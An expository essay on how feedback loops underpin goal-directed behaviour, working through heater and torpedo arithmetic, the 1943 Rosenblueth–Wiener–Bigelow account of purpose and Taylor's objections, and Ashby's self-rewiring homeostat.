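# How Feedback Loops Form Goals: From Cybernetic Machines to Reinforcement Learning Agents

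## Feedback loops and the parts of a goal

In a feedback loop, the effects of a system's actions come back to the system and alter what it does next. The loops that matter for the study of goals measure some quantity, compare it with a standard, and act on the difference. A thermostat does this with the temperature of a room, and a driver does it with the speed of a car. Since the 1940s, engineers, physiologists, psychologists and computer scientists have used such loops to explain how something built of ordinary parts can have a goal, pursue it, track its progress and sometimes swap the goal for another. Their cases range from a target-seeking torpedo to language-model agents. The explanation appeals partly because it needs no causes in the future. Cziko, in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, stresses that a system's final state has no influence on it beforehand; the system already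 contains a goal state, compares present conditions with it, and acts on the difference.

Feedback machines are much older than the theory of feedback. Cziko's *The Engineering of Purpose* begins with a water clock from Alexandria in the third century BC, whose float valve kept the water at a constant level, and dates James Watt's governor for steam engines to 1788. In Watt's device, two metal balls swing outward as the engine speeds up, and a linkage narrows the steam valve. When the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out the mathematics of such devices in his 1868 paper *On Governors*. Physiologists developed the same idea by studying the body. Claude Bernard argued in the nineteenth century that a free life depends on a stable internal environment, and Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" for that stability, in 1926 according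 to the medical reference StatPearls. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, explains that Cannon chose the Greek root for "similar" over the one for "same" because the body's conditions may vary within a range. In 1943 the mathematician Norbert Wiener and two colleagues proposed defining purpose by negative feedback. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, then named the field of control and communication after the Greek word for steersman, partly in honour of Maxwell, since "governor" descends from the same word.

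### A heated room

Take a room with a heater on a cold day. The room loses heat in proportion to the gap between its own temperature, T, and the temperature outside, T_out. With a suitable unit of heat, the loss is simply T − T_out. Suppose the heater's output grows in proportion to how far the room falls short of the temperature on the dial, r. The output is then G(r − T), where G is some fixed number. (Many household thermostats just switch the heat on and off. A heater with a sliding output makes the arithmetic easier.)

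The dial setting r is the reference value, which the loop compares with its measurement. Engineers call it a set point when it stays fixed. The thermometer's reading is the measured value, and r minus that reading is the error. G is the gain, the heat the loop supplies per degree of error. The room's temperature is the controlled variable, the quantity the loop keeps near the reference value. Anything else that changes the temperature, such as the weather or an open window, is a disturbance.

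The whole arrangement is negative feedback, in which a measured deviation from a standard causes action that reduces the deviation. Wiener calls it "negative" because the feedback opposes what the system is already doing. In positive feedback, a deviation causes action that increases it, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

The temperature settles where the heater supplies exactly what the room loses:

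T − T_out = G(r − T), which gives T = (T_out + G·r) / (1 + G).

With the dial at 20, a gain of 9 and an outside temperature of 10 degrees, T is (10 + 180)/10, or 19, and the heater gives 9 units. If the outside temperature falls to 0, T falls to 180/10, or 18. If the heater stayed fixed at 9 units instead, the room would fall to 9. The same drop outside therefore cools the regulated room by one degree and the unregulated room by ten. In general, the loop divides the effect of the weather by 1 + G.

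Wiener derives a more general expression of the same form. If a motor multiplies its input by A, and the loop subtracts a fraction λ of the output from the input, the whole system multiplies its input by A/(1 + λA). When A is the gain G and λ is 1, this becomes G/(1 + G), the factor that multiplies r in the room example. The expression also shows why a loop can work well even with bad parts. If the heater ages until its gain drops from 9 to 6, and it is 10 degrees outside, the room cools only from 19 to about 18.6 degrees. A fixed heater that lost a third of its output would leave the room at 16. Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, used this principle in 1927 for undersea telephone cables, whose vacuum tubes weakened over the years and could not be replaced on the ocean floor. As Cziko recounts, Black built amplifiers with far more amplification than the cable needed and used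 negative feedback to reduce it, so that the ageing of the tubes had almost no effect on performance.

Nothing in the room measures the weather, yet when the cold front arrives, the heater's output doubles from 9 units to 18 while the room's temperature changes by one degree. Somebody who watched only the heater might well conclude that it was responding to the cold outside. Cziko makes the same point with a car's cruise control, which adjusts the engine's power to hold 65 miles per hour up a hill, into a headwind or with a trailer attached, though its only sensor measures speed.

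Strictly, the loop regulates the thermometer's reading, and it regulates the room's temperature only through that reading. If the thermometer hangs over a lamp and reads two degrees high, then with 10 degrees outside, the room settles at 17.2 while the thermometer shows 19.2. What a loop controls therefore depends on its sensor as well as its dial.

### The leftover error, and the cost of removing it

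With this design, the room never quite reaches 20, because at 20 the error would be zero, the heater would give no heat, and the room would cool. Maxwell found the same flaw in a class of machines. If a device resists an engine's excess speed with a force proportional to the excess, any lasting increase in driving power leaves the engine running permanently a little faster. Maxwell, following the engineer C. W. Siemens, thought such devices should be called moderators. A true governor has an additional moving part that keeps increasing the resistance while the speed is too high, and comes to rest only when the speed is back to normal.

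The room's equivalent is a valve that slowly opens while the temperature is below 20 and slowly closes while it is above. The valve can stop moving only when the error is zero, and it then stays where past errors have moved it, so the heat keeps flowing. Engineers now call this integral action, and *PI control*, a tutorial on the subject, presents it as the standard cure for a steady error. The other remedy is to use a very high gain.

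| Outside temperature | Heater fixed at 9 units | Loop with gain 9 | Loop with gain 99 | Loop with creeping valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 19 | 19.9 | 20 |
| 0 | 9 | 18 | 19.8 | 20 |

The table gives only the temperatures at which the room would settle, but a loop may never settle. According to Zywno's *Introduction to Control Systems*, high gain keeps the steady error small but increases oscillation and wear, and can make the loop unstable. The usual cause of instability is delay. If a room responds instantly to a heater whose output follows an hour-old reading, then with a gain of 2, a deviation of one degree comes back an hour later as two degrees the other way, then as four, then as eight. With a gain of one half, the deviation dies out. Real heating systems combine some delay with gradual warming. Wiener calculates that a pure delay permits a gain of at most 1, whereas a single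 sluggish stage, such as a room that warms up slowly, permits any gain.

Maxwell reported on a governor with adjustable strength, built by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin. As Jenkin turned up the strength, the regulation became quicker, until the governor broke into a "dancing motion" and the main shaft began to jerk. Maxwell traced this to a condition on the roots of an equation, and his remedy was to hang one of the moving parts in a viscous liquid. A system that has a standard and acts on its error can therefore still fail to reach the standard if the strength or timing of the action doesn't suit the thing acted on.

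### What this loop cannot do

The heated room has a standard, detects errors and acts to reduce them, which is a fair part of what people mean by pursuing a goal. Its limits become clear when the feedback loop malfunctions.

Suppose an electrician swaps two wires, so that the heater now responds to T − r. A room at 19 gets no heat and cools to the outside temperature of 10. A room that happens to start above 21.25 gains heat faster than it loses it and grows hotter until the heater reaches its maximum. The thermometer still works and so does the comparison: in the cold room an error of ten degrees sits in the circuit for as long as anyone cares to leave it there. But no part of the device responds to the fact that the error persists, or tries the wires the other way round. (The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that does rewire itself in this situation.)

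The loop cannot change r either, and its error alone should not determine r. The error falls to zero if the heater brings the room to the temperature on the dial, but also if something turns the dial to the room's temperature. A thermostat that adjusted its own setting to reduce its error would soon settle on 10 degrees in a 10-degree room, with no error. Any useful change to r has to depend on something besides the error that r defines.

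### Three meanings of goal formation

"Goal formation" can refer to at least three different events, and a mechanism that produces one may not produce the others.

A system may acquire its first standard for some quantity. Cruise control is a minimal example. Nothing in the device specifies a speed until the driver presses the "set" button, which stores the car's current speed. The feedback loop plays no part in setting this standard and begins operating only after it is stored.

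A system may also derive a new goal from one it already has. Wiener describes how ships that steer by gyrocompass do this with two loops. The quartermaster sets a course. The gap between that course and the compass heading determines an angle for the rudder, and a second loop works the valves of the steering engine until the rudder reaches that angle. The rudder's reference value changes as the ship turns, but it is always derived from the course. The second loop is needed because, on Wiener's analysis, no amount of feedback would stabilise the ship if the deviation from the course directly set the speed at which the rudder turns. A machine can therefore produce new goals, in this sense, without choosing where the ship goes.

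Lastly, a system may revise or drop a goal. Cziko imagines a driver who keeps the car at the speed limit, then slows down when snow begins to fall, even though the limit has just gone up. The speed error was near zero when the driver chose the lower speed, so the speed loop cannot have prompted the change.

One event can fall under two of these descriptions. The driver in the snow has revised a target speed, and may also have derived the new speed from an ongoing concern to arrive alive. Which description fits depends on what else the driver is controlling. That is a fact about the inside of the system, and we may not be able to infer it from the driver's behaviour on one road.

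### Four questions to ask of any loop

We can compare very different systems by asking four questions: where the system holds its standard, what acts on the error, what can change the standard, and what criterion guides the change. In a thermostat, the dial's position holds the standard and a heater acts on the error. A person can change the standard by turning the dial, and the criterion is whatever that person cares about, such as the chill or the fuel bill, which is not represented in the device. A programmable thermostat that drops to 16°C at eleven each night changes its own reference value, but it follows a schedule that somebody entered and has no way to judge whether that schedule is good.

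The first question is sometimes hard to answer because a standard need not be a number on a dial. In Jenkin's governor, the normal speed depends on a hanging weight and on the friction between two surfaces, and Maxwell remarks that nobody can keep those surfaces always in the same condition. As they wear, the speed that the governor maintains drifts. The governor's standard has then changed without any criterion guiding the change, so the fourth question has to be separate from the third.

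The body keeps its temperature within narrow limits, though it has no visible dial for setting them. Wiener notes that a variation of half a degree centigrade is generally a sign of illness and that a lasting change of five degrees is scarcely compatible with life. Billman adds that higher centres can shift the range that a bodily loop maintains, to support what the animal is doing. These centres are themselves part of the organism and are presumably regulated by standards of their own.

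Error can change the system as well as its surroundings. In machines that learn, the outcome of an action alters the rule that produced the action. In reinforcement learning, the agent is trained to accumulate a number called the reward, which serves many of the same functions as the reference value in the room example.

Cziko distinguishes engineered from living systems by their answers to the third question. An operator sets a machine's reference value from outside, whereas a driver's arises somewhere in the brain, and a road sign or a passenger's request cannot guarantee that the driver will adopt a particular speed. Cziko is right about this difference, but it takes more than being closed to outside control to make a system like a driver. A cruise control with the wires to its buttons cut would be no more like a driver, even though nobody outside could set its speed. A driver also has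 something deeper inside that sets the reference value, such as a concern for arriving alive. The four questions apply to that concern too, including where the driver holds it, what could change it, and by what criterion.

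## The target-seeking torpedo: purpose defined as negative feedback

By the start of the Second World War, aeroplanes flew too fast for the existing methods of aiming guns at them. Wiener explains that a plane's speed had become a sizeable fraction of the shell's, so a gunner had to fire at the point where the two would meet. He and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict this point from the plane's path so far. The simplest prediction extends the path in a straight line, but pilots under fire swerve. Wiener thought that they cannot swerve freely, because too sharp a turn makes the pilot black out or the plane break up, the controls take time to act, and a pilot under that much strain will probably fall back on his training. The plane's past path might therefore partly predict where it would go next, even when it swerved.

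A man usually pointed the gun and another flew the target, so Wiener and Bigelow also needed a mathematical description of how people steer. They came to think that feedback was an extremely important part of voluntary action. A person decides to pick up a pencil without choosing which muscles to contract, and the movement then brings the pencil closer, stage by stage, to being picked up. The nervous system therefore needs continual information about how much remains to be done, from the eyes or from the sense of where the limbs are. Wiener notes that patients who have lost this limb sense, as happens in syphilis of the spinal cord, cannot pick up the pencil unless sight or something else replaces it.

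If too little feedback disables people, too much might do so as well. The two men knew that a ship's steering engine whose feedback is too abrupt swings the rudder too far one way, then even farther the other way, until the mechanism breaks down. They asked Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist at Harvard Medical School, whether any patients overshot in a similar way when they reached for an object. He answered at once that some did. The condition is called purpose tremor, and it often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

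*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) turned this idea into a general account of purpose. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, calls the gun predictor project "not a success". Wiener concedes that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify a special device for predicting curved flight, though the mathematics found other uses.

### Sorting behaviour

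The seven-page paper begins with the behaviouristic method, which studies an object's output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and its input (the outside events that modify it), but leaves out its internal structure. The paper contrasts this with a "functional" method, which examines how the object is put together. It then defines behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings and classifies it through a series of divisions.

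"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first divides behaviour into active and passive according to the source of its energy. In active behaviour, the object supplies the energy for its own output. A thrown object is passive because all its energy came from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive because it controls its flight using energy that stays in the air around it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Any other active behaviour is purposeless, or random. By this definition, not all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to be purposeless. A clock has a purpose for its maker and runs in an orderly way, but its movement leads to no particular final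 condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but people can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to how it performs. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, however, is "intrinsically purposeful", and the paper says engineers coined the term "servomechanism" for such machines.

Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve negative feedback. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls the behaviour teleological, an old philosophical word for whatever concerns ends, if signals from the goal modify the action while it is under way. A snake striking at a frog gets no such signals, because the strike is over before an impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. A machine that cannot detect light may likewise run into a lamp because somebody pointed it that way.

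"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which seems to contradict its category of purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a snake's strike at a frog. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that the paper uses "feedback" loosely here, so that the signal from the frog that sets off the strike counts, whereas teleological behaviour needs signals throughout. This accounts for the snake but not for the blind machine, which never receives a signal from the lamp.

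The last division concerns prediction. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls the cat's behaviour first-order prediction, because the cat foresees one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, since the thrower must foresee the paths of both target and stone, and shooting with a sling or a bow is of a higher order still. Both the senses and the nervous system limit prediction. According to the paper, a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because smell gives it only spatial information. The paper also suggests, without reporting any experiments, that the nervous systems of rats and dogs probably cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction.

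### When correction makes the error grow

Suppose a torpedo is 10 metres to one side of its proper line. At each step it measures its distance from the line and moves back toward it by k times that distance. The new error is then (1 − k) times the old one. A negative error means the torpedo is on the opposite side of the line from where it started.

| k | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
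|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | −1.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| 2.2 | 10 | −12 | 14.4 | −17.3 | 20.7 |

In every row the torpedo measures its error correctly and turns the right way. In the bottom row it simply turns too far, and each overshoot calls for a larger correction than the last. (The limit is 2 here, whereas the heater with the hour-old reading became unstable above a gain of 1. The heater's output replaces its previous output, but each shift of the torpedo adds to the shifts before it.)

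Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving lamp but swings more and more widely until it misses. They compare it with a cerebellar patient who shows no obvious disturbance at rest. When he is asked to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, he swings it more and more widely as it gets nearer, and the water spills. They "venture to suggest" that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback mechanisms in purposeful movement.

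The comparison carries some weight because Wiener and Bigelow reasoned from machines that this kind of disorder should exist before Rosenblueth told them that it did. But the tremor is better evidence that voluntary movement depends on feedback than that the cerebellum controls it, because a fault in any of several places could make the swings grow.

The same arithmetic shows why prediction matters. If the target moves 5 metres sideways at each step, a torpedo with a k of 1 stays 5 metres behind because it always moves to where the target just was. Adding the expected 5 metres to each correction removes the lag. But when the target suddenly reverses, the predicting torpedo is 10 metres off, while the simple one is only 5 metres off. Wiener and Bigelow had a related problem with their gun predictor. The better it anticipated smooth curves, the more easily small irregularities made it oscillate.

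### Purpose without a cause in the future

The paper's central claim defines teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by an error, the difference between the object's state at any time and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". The paper argues that teleology was discredited because people took it to mean that a later event causes an earlier one, and that scientists who rightly rejected backward causation also discarded the useful idea of purpose. Under the new definition, the opposite of teleology is non-teleology rather than determinism, so a fully deterministic torpedo can be teleological.

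In *The Engineering of Purpose*, Cziko reads the paper as explaining purpose through present causes that act in a circle. A target-seeking torpedo does work that way, but the paper calls purposefulness "quite independent of causality, initial or final". Nahas thinks the paper most likely means that causes belong to the functional study of a thing's insides, while purposes belong to the behaviouristic study of what it does. If so, the circle of causes explains why a torpedo fits the definition of purpose but is not part of that definition.

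This makes it hard to see what "intrinsically purposeful" could mean. If a torpedo and a well-aimed shell hit the same ship, an observer sees the same final condition both times. The observer can tell them apart from outside if the ship turns after the launch and only the torpedo turns too. But that test detects feedback without settling what the goal is. Suppose the torpedo steers by sound and the ship tows a noisemaker. The torpedo goes for the noisemaker, and its whole course fits the goal "reach the loudest noise" better than "reach the ship", though the navy meant it to hit the ship.

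"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" acknowledges part of the problem. It calls its definition of purposeful behaviour "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but keeps the concept because it is useful. It also insists that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation, and argues that when an experimenter stimulates the motor cortex, the muscles move but no purpose is activated. That may well be right, but it is a claim about the inside of an organism, which the paper's method was supposed to leave out.

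### Taylor's objections and the reply

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, examined the paper's definitions one by one in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950). He noted that a perfectly static object "behaves", on the paper's definition, as long as the things around it move. The paper also never defines "correlation", which Taylor took to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation. That requirement is so weak that a clockwork car meets it by running into a skirting board and staying there until its spring runs down. The car has used its own energy to reach a final condition in a definite spatial relation to another object. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

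Wimsatt (1970) observes in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'* that critics such as Taylor mainly attacked the black-box method and the word "teleological", while both sides took the concept of feedback more or less for granted. Taylor did not dispute that torpedoes correct their errors.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue of the journal, complaining that Taylor himself had offered no account of purpose. Nahas reports that they still wanted purpose to be recognisable from the nature of the act, not the structure of the thing that acts. They also widened their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel.

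Counting a compass as purposeful seems to make the definition too broad. If somebody pushes the needle aside, it swings back to north, and from outside it may look like a motorised pointer that measures its angle and corrects it. But the pointer has a standard separate from the forces that move it, so somebody could reset it to north-east. The needle only comes to rest along the magnetic field. Purpose in this wide sense covers anything that settles, and to find out whether a thing also has a standard, we would have to examine its structure or try to change the setting.

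Rosenblueth and Wiener's best example is a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls replaced the human driver. Over the next hundred metres, there is perhaps no difference. But a human driver might brake if he recognised the man as his brother, and the mechanical controls would not unless their builder had designed them to. Rosenblueth and Wiener could fairly answer that braking is behaviour too, but then a single chase doesn't show enough of the driver's behaviour to establish his goals.

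In his rejoinder, also in that issue, Taylor accepted the complaint and described purpose in terms of desire and belief. He used both words broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold, even if he never thought about it. He remarked that people can find out what they are trying to do without watching their own behaviour. He also pointed out that the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had discussed virtually the same thesis in 1917, using the thermostat and the steam governor as examples. Perry had doubted that such devices act for the sake of anything. According to Nahas, Perry reserved that description for animals that learn, whose "higher propensity" keeps them trying and determines what counts as success.

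Taylor's account fits the human driver well and rules out purpose in the torpedo. It leaves open what arrangement of physical parts would amount to a desire, the question negative feedback was meant to help answer.

### Looking for something that is not there

Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that reaching a goal requires signals from the goal. Perry had described a case that causes trouble for this view in 1918. Someone hunting for a pin is not responding to any particular pin, and can keep hunting when there is no pin in the room. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this problem against the feedback account in 1959, since a pin that does not exist cannot send signals to guide the search.

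The natural reply is that the standard is inside the searcher. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* similarly argues that past experience guides a person looking for misplaced car keys. Whether this reply works for a machine depends on what that machine's standard is.

Nahas describes a simple swimming creature imagined in 1915 by Edwin Holt, a psychologist and colleague of Perry's. A light receptor on each side of its body drives the fin on the opposite side, so the creature turns until a lamp's light falls equally on both receptors, and swims towards the lamp. In effect, its standard is a difference of zero between the light reaching each receptor. In complete darkness the difference is also zero, so there is no error, neither fin moves, and the creature isn't searching for anything.

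The reply succeeds for a machine that stores a brightness of 10 as its reference value and wanders while its reading is lower. In darkness it reads 0, so the error is 10 and it keeps wandering whether or not a lamp exists. It also stops at any lamp that is bright enough, which matches Perry's remark that the hunter wants no particular pin.

It succeeds, but it weakens the 1943 paper's account. The machine needs signals from its surroundings, but none from the goal. Its goal can't be a relation to an actual object, since there may be no such object. An observer who sees the machine wandering in the dark can't tell what would make it stop without trying various things or looking inside it. The error is also less informative than the torpedo's. It shows that the machine has not found a lamp, but not where to look, so the machine needs a way of searching as well as a standard.

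Moving the standard inside the machine does not explain how it got there. In the torpedo, the sensor and steering circuits embody the standard and the rudder acts on the error, but only people can change the target, and the machine does not contain their reasons for choosing it. The philosopher Hans Jonas later accused cybernetics of confusing serving a purpose with carrying one out. A torpedo that could anticipate every zigzag would hit more ships, but people would still have decided that it should hit them. The paper's account of voluntary action has a similar gap. It explains how feedback brings a glass to the mouth once a person has decided to drink, but not why they decided to or what would make them put the glass down.

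## Ashby's homeostat: a machine that rewires itself to stay within limits

A torpedo with crossed steering wires would make its own error grow, like the miswired heater. Rosenblueth and colleagues could take the right wiring for granted because an engineer had done it, but nobody wires up a kitten's behaviour towards a fire. A kitten may stalk its first fire, sniff at it or walk into it, yet a grown cat sits where it is comfortably warm and moves back when the fire burns fiercer. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) asked what sort of machine could make that change without help.

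Ashby directed research at Barnwood House in Gloucester, and Haug (2016), in *The Thinking Machine*, calls him a central figure in post-war British cybernetics. He built the homeostat to test his theory, and *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, by Battle, says it was completed in March 1948. The machine is fairly easy to explain, although Battle quotes a writer of the 1950s who thought it the most "inexplicable" yet built.

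### Variables that must stay within limits

Ashby defined "better" behaviour in terms of survival, so that judging a cat's behaviour better than a kitten's would not depend on anyone's opinion of how kittens ought to behave. He called a quantity an essential variable if it must stay within limits for the system to survive. Systolic blood pressure is essential because a man will soon die if his falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one has little effect. An observer can find the essential variables by displacing one quantity after another. The effects of most displacements fade, but a large change in an essential variable also changes pulse, breathing and temperature until the animal has become something very different.

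Ashby defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within physiological limits. Any value within those limits is acceptable. For example, glands and organs keep blood glucose between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent, and a cat by the fire positions itself so that its skin is neither too hot nor too cold.

### Four magnets and four switches

The homeostat has four identical units. On top of each, a magnet swings on a pivot, and the magnet's angle from its central position is the unit's main variable. The magnet carries a wire that dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end. As the magnet turns, the wire picks up a different voltage, and a circuit converts this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the angle. The unit sends the current to the other three units and back to itself, and coils in each unit use the incoming currents to push its magnet. Every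 connection has a direction and a strength. With some settings, the magnets move to the centre and resist being displaced. With others, even the smallest displacement grows until the magnets swing far out to the side.

So far this is an ordinary feedback system with several parts. Ashby added a stepping switch, or uniselector, to each unit. The switch has 25 positions, and each sets different connection values, which he took from a published table of random numbers. The switch does not move while the magnet stays near the centre. When the magnet passes about 45 degrees, a relay closes and the switch steps to its next position, then steps again every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back. Four switches give 390,625 combinations.

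The machine therefore has two feedback loops, which Di Paolo (2006) calls "double feedback" in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*. In the fast loop, a deviation produces currents that move the magnets. In the slow loop, a large deviation changes the connections through which the fast loop works, and these changes continue until the magnets stay within their limits. The changes are made without any information about which connection is at fault or which new one would be better. Ashby uses the term "ultrastability" for a system's ability to reach a stable arrangement by changing its own wiring whenever a variable leaves its limits.

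A simplified pair of units shows what the slow loop has to find. Let x and y be the angles of the two magnets, and let each unit oppose its own deviation with a strength of 1. If a is the effect of y on x, and b is the effect of x on y, then:

rate of change of x = −x + a·y

rate of change of y = b·x − y

The pair settles at the centre if a times b is less than 1, and runs away if it is more than 1. With a at 2 and b at −1, the product is −2 and the pair is stable. If a is reversed to −2, the product becomes 2 and the magnets run away. Changing b to +1 brings the product back to −2, although the same change would have made the pair unstable before a was reversed. A switch that controls only b can therefore repair a fault in a, because stability depends on the product of the two connections.

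### Reversed wires and a glass fibre

In the simplest trial, Ashby used one unit whose output fed back to its own magnet through its switch. When he pushed the magnet aside, it came back. He then reversed the connection, so that each deviation grew. The magnet passed its limit, and the switch stepped to a new position, which happened to restore stability. He reversed the connection again. This time three positions failed before the fourth worked. If about half the positions have the right sign, a search takes two steps on average, so searches of one and four steps are consistent with chance.

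With two units, Ashby controlled the connection from the first to the second by hand, and a switch controlled the return connection. Each time he reversed his connection, the switch kept stepping until it had reversed the return connection too, just as b had to change sign in the example.

He also tested the machine on a change he had not thought of when he built it. With three units running stably, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together. The joint made the system unstable, the switches stepped, and the machine settled again. When he lifted the fibre away, the machine became unstable once more, because the settings it had reached worked only with the joint in place.

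The two-unit equations show how this can happen. Suppose each magnet pushes the other in the opposite direction with a strength of 2, so that a and b are both −2. Their product is 4, and free magnets fly apart to opposite sides. A fibre that holds them together prevents this movement, and the joined pair returns to the centre. The settings that survive the search therefore depend on the fibre, although no part of the machine represents it.

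Ashby compares the homeostat with an aeroplane's automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary autopilot to the ailerons in reverse, it will increase any slight roll, and will go on doing so "to the very end". A homeostat connected the same way would also make the roll worse at first, but once the roll passed the limit, the homeostat's connections would change until they brought the plane level.

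This thought experiment favors the homeostat, because a plane on its side may not have time for several trials of two or three seconds each. Elsewhere in the book, Ashby acknowledges that if a system changes settings too quickly, a good one has no time to show its effect, and if it changes them too slowly, a bad one does serious damage. The method also fails in environments where a small step triggers sudden disaster, because the machine changes nothing until a deviation has grown large. Ashby points out that traps work because animals often fail in the same circumstances.

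### A pond animal and a rat

Ashby claimed that living things learn in this way. His first example was Stentor, a single-celled pond animal with no nervous system. It lives in a tube and draws in food by beating the small hairs, or cilia, around its mouth. The zoologist H. S. Jennings released a cloud of carmine grains into the water. At first the animal did not respond. Then it bent to one side, and when the grains kept coming, it briefly reversed its cilia to drive the water away. When that failed, it contracted into its tube for about half a minute. From then on it contracted as soon as the carmine reached it, and after ten or fifteen minutes of this it broke loose and swam away.

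This is ultrastability only if Stentor contains variables that act like the switches, keeping one value for a while and then jumping to another when conditions inside the animal become abnormal. Ashby argues that such variables must exist. If a drug slows a frog's heart in every test one day and quickens it in every test the next, something must have changed between the two days and stayed constant during each. But he admits that direct evidence of these variables in living organisms was "almost entirely lacking".

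The order of Stentor's reactions also fits Ashby's theory less well than he suggests. He defines trial and error as a process in which each trial differs from the last but has no other particular relation to it. Jennings reports that Stentor usually bends before it reverses its cilia, and contracts only if both fail. It seems to try the responses that interfere less with feeding first, since it cannot feed while contracted inside its tube. That looks more like an inherited sequence than a random search.

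The psychologist O. H. Mowrer put rats in a box with an electrified metal floor and a pedal that stopped the shocks. A rat would jump, run, squeal and bite the floor until it eventually pressed the pedal. After about ten trials, it usually went straight to the pedal. On Ashby's account, the shocks excite the rat's brain, and this excitation changes the links between what the rat feels and how it moves. The links keep changing until they produce a movement that ends the excitation. Because the pedal is part of the feedback loop, this process adapts the brain to the pedal even though the two are not directly connected.

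This explains why the thrashing ends in useful behaviour, but not why the rat improved over ten trials. Ashby concedes that a homeostat's success is either zero or complete, whereas a puppy becomes steadier on its legs day by day. He also concedes a worse difference, which is that a homeostat that adapts to one environment and then to another has to start from scratch when it returns to the first.

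### The time a random search takes

Even a search that is certain to succeed is useless if it takes too long. Suppose that each of n parts needs a suitable setting and has a probability p of finding one in any trial, independently of the others. If all n must succeed in the same trial, the chance of success is pⁿ, and the search takes 1/pⁿ trials on average. Ashby compares this with two easier cases. In the first, the parts search one after another, and each keeps its setting once it succeeds, which takes n/p trials on average. In the second, all the parts search at once, and each keeps its setting once it succeeds. The table gives the average number of trials when p is one half.

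| Parts | All must succeed in the same trial | One part after another | All at once, each keeping its success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 8 | about 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | about 5 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | about 6 |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | 2,000 | about 11 |

At one trial a second, twenty parts that must all succeed together need about twelve days, and a thousand need some 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. The same thousand parts working in succession need 33 minutes. (Ashby prints 8 minutes for this and half a second for the last case. Both figures are too low, but his argument does not depend on them.)

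Whether one connection's setting works depends on the others, so the settings can't be treated as independent coin tosses. Ashby therefore also drew sets of connections from a table of random numbers and tested whether each set would be stable. When two variables affect themselves and each other at random, the chance of stability is one in four. He says his results for larger systems prove little, but they suggested to him that a large system assembled at random will probably be unstable. By his count, the human brain has about 10 billion nerve cells. He says "we would wait for ever" for one arrangement that gave us all our adult abilities at once.

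Ashby's remedy was to drop the assumption that every part affects every other part all the time. Completely separate parts would search quickly, but they could not coordinate. A learner driver can practise steering without changing gear on an empty road, but a sharp corner on an ordinary journey requires her to steer, work the accelerator and change gear. Ashby proposed a "multistable" system, made of many small ultrastable systems whose connections come and go. Many variables in nerves stay constant until their input crosses a threshold, and while constant they pass no changes between the parts on either side. If only a few variables are active at a time, the search is about as hard as in a system with only those few. What the system learned earlier also survives if inactive variables separate it from whatever is changing.

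In one homeostat trial, Ashby placed bars in two of the troughs so that unit 1 interacted with unit 2 when its magnet was on one side of the centre, and with unit 3 when it was on the other. The first new switch setting made units 1 and 2 stable together but not 1 and 3. The second stabilised 1 and 3 but lost the stability of 1 and 2. The third also failed to stabilise both pairs, and the fourth succeeded. Because both pairs used the same switches, the machine could not keep its first success while it looked for another. Avoiding this requires a problem that divides into parts and a system that happens to divide in the same places. Ashby argued, plausibly, that most natural environments divide in this way.

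### Homeostats that move

Ashby mentioned in passing that a mobile homeostat could look for bright places if its limits were set suitably. Battle (2014), in *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, put one into a simulated robot and measured how long it took to settle. It took longer when units were added and less time when connections between units were removed. Both results match the direction Ashby's calculation predicts, although the simulated system was far smaller than one with a thousand parts, let alone a brain.

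Battle then built a physical robot with two units, one for each motor, and no connection between them. Each unit could affect the other only by moving the robot, which changed the light reaching its four sensors. Every three seconds, the robot checked whether the light level and motor outputs were within limits, and picked new random connections if they were not. Battle counted a setting as stable if it lasted a minute. In one stable setting, the robot drove backwards around the lamp, circling it every 6.7 seconds, and the light never fell below the minimum.

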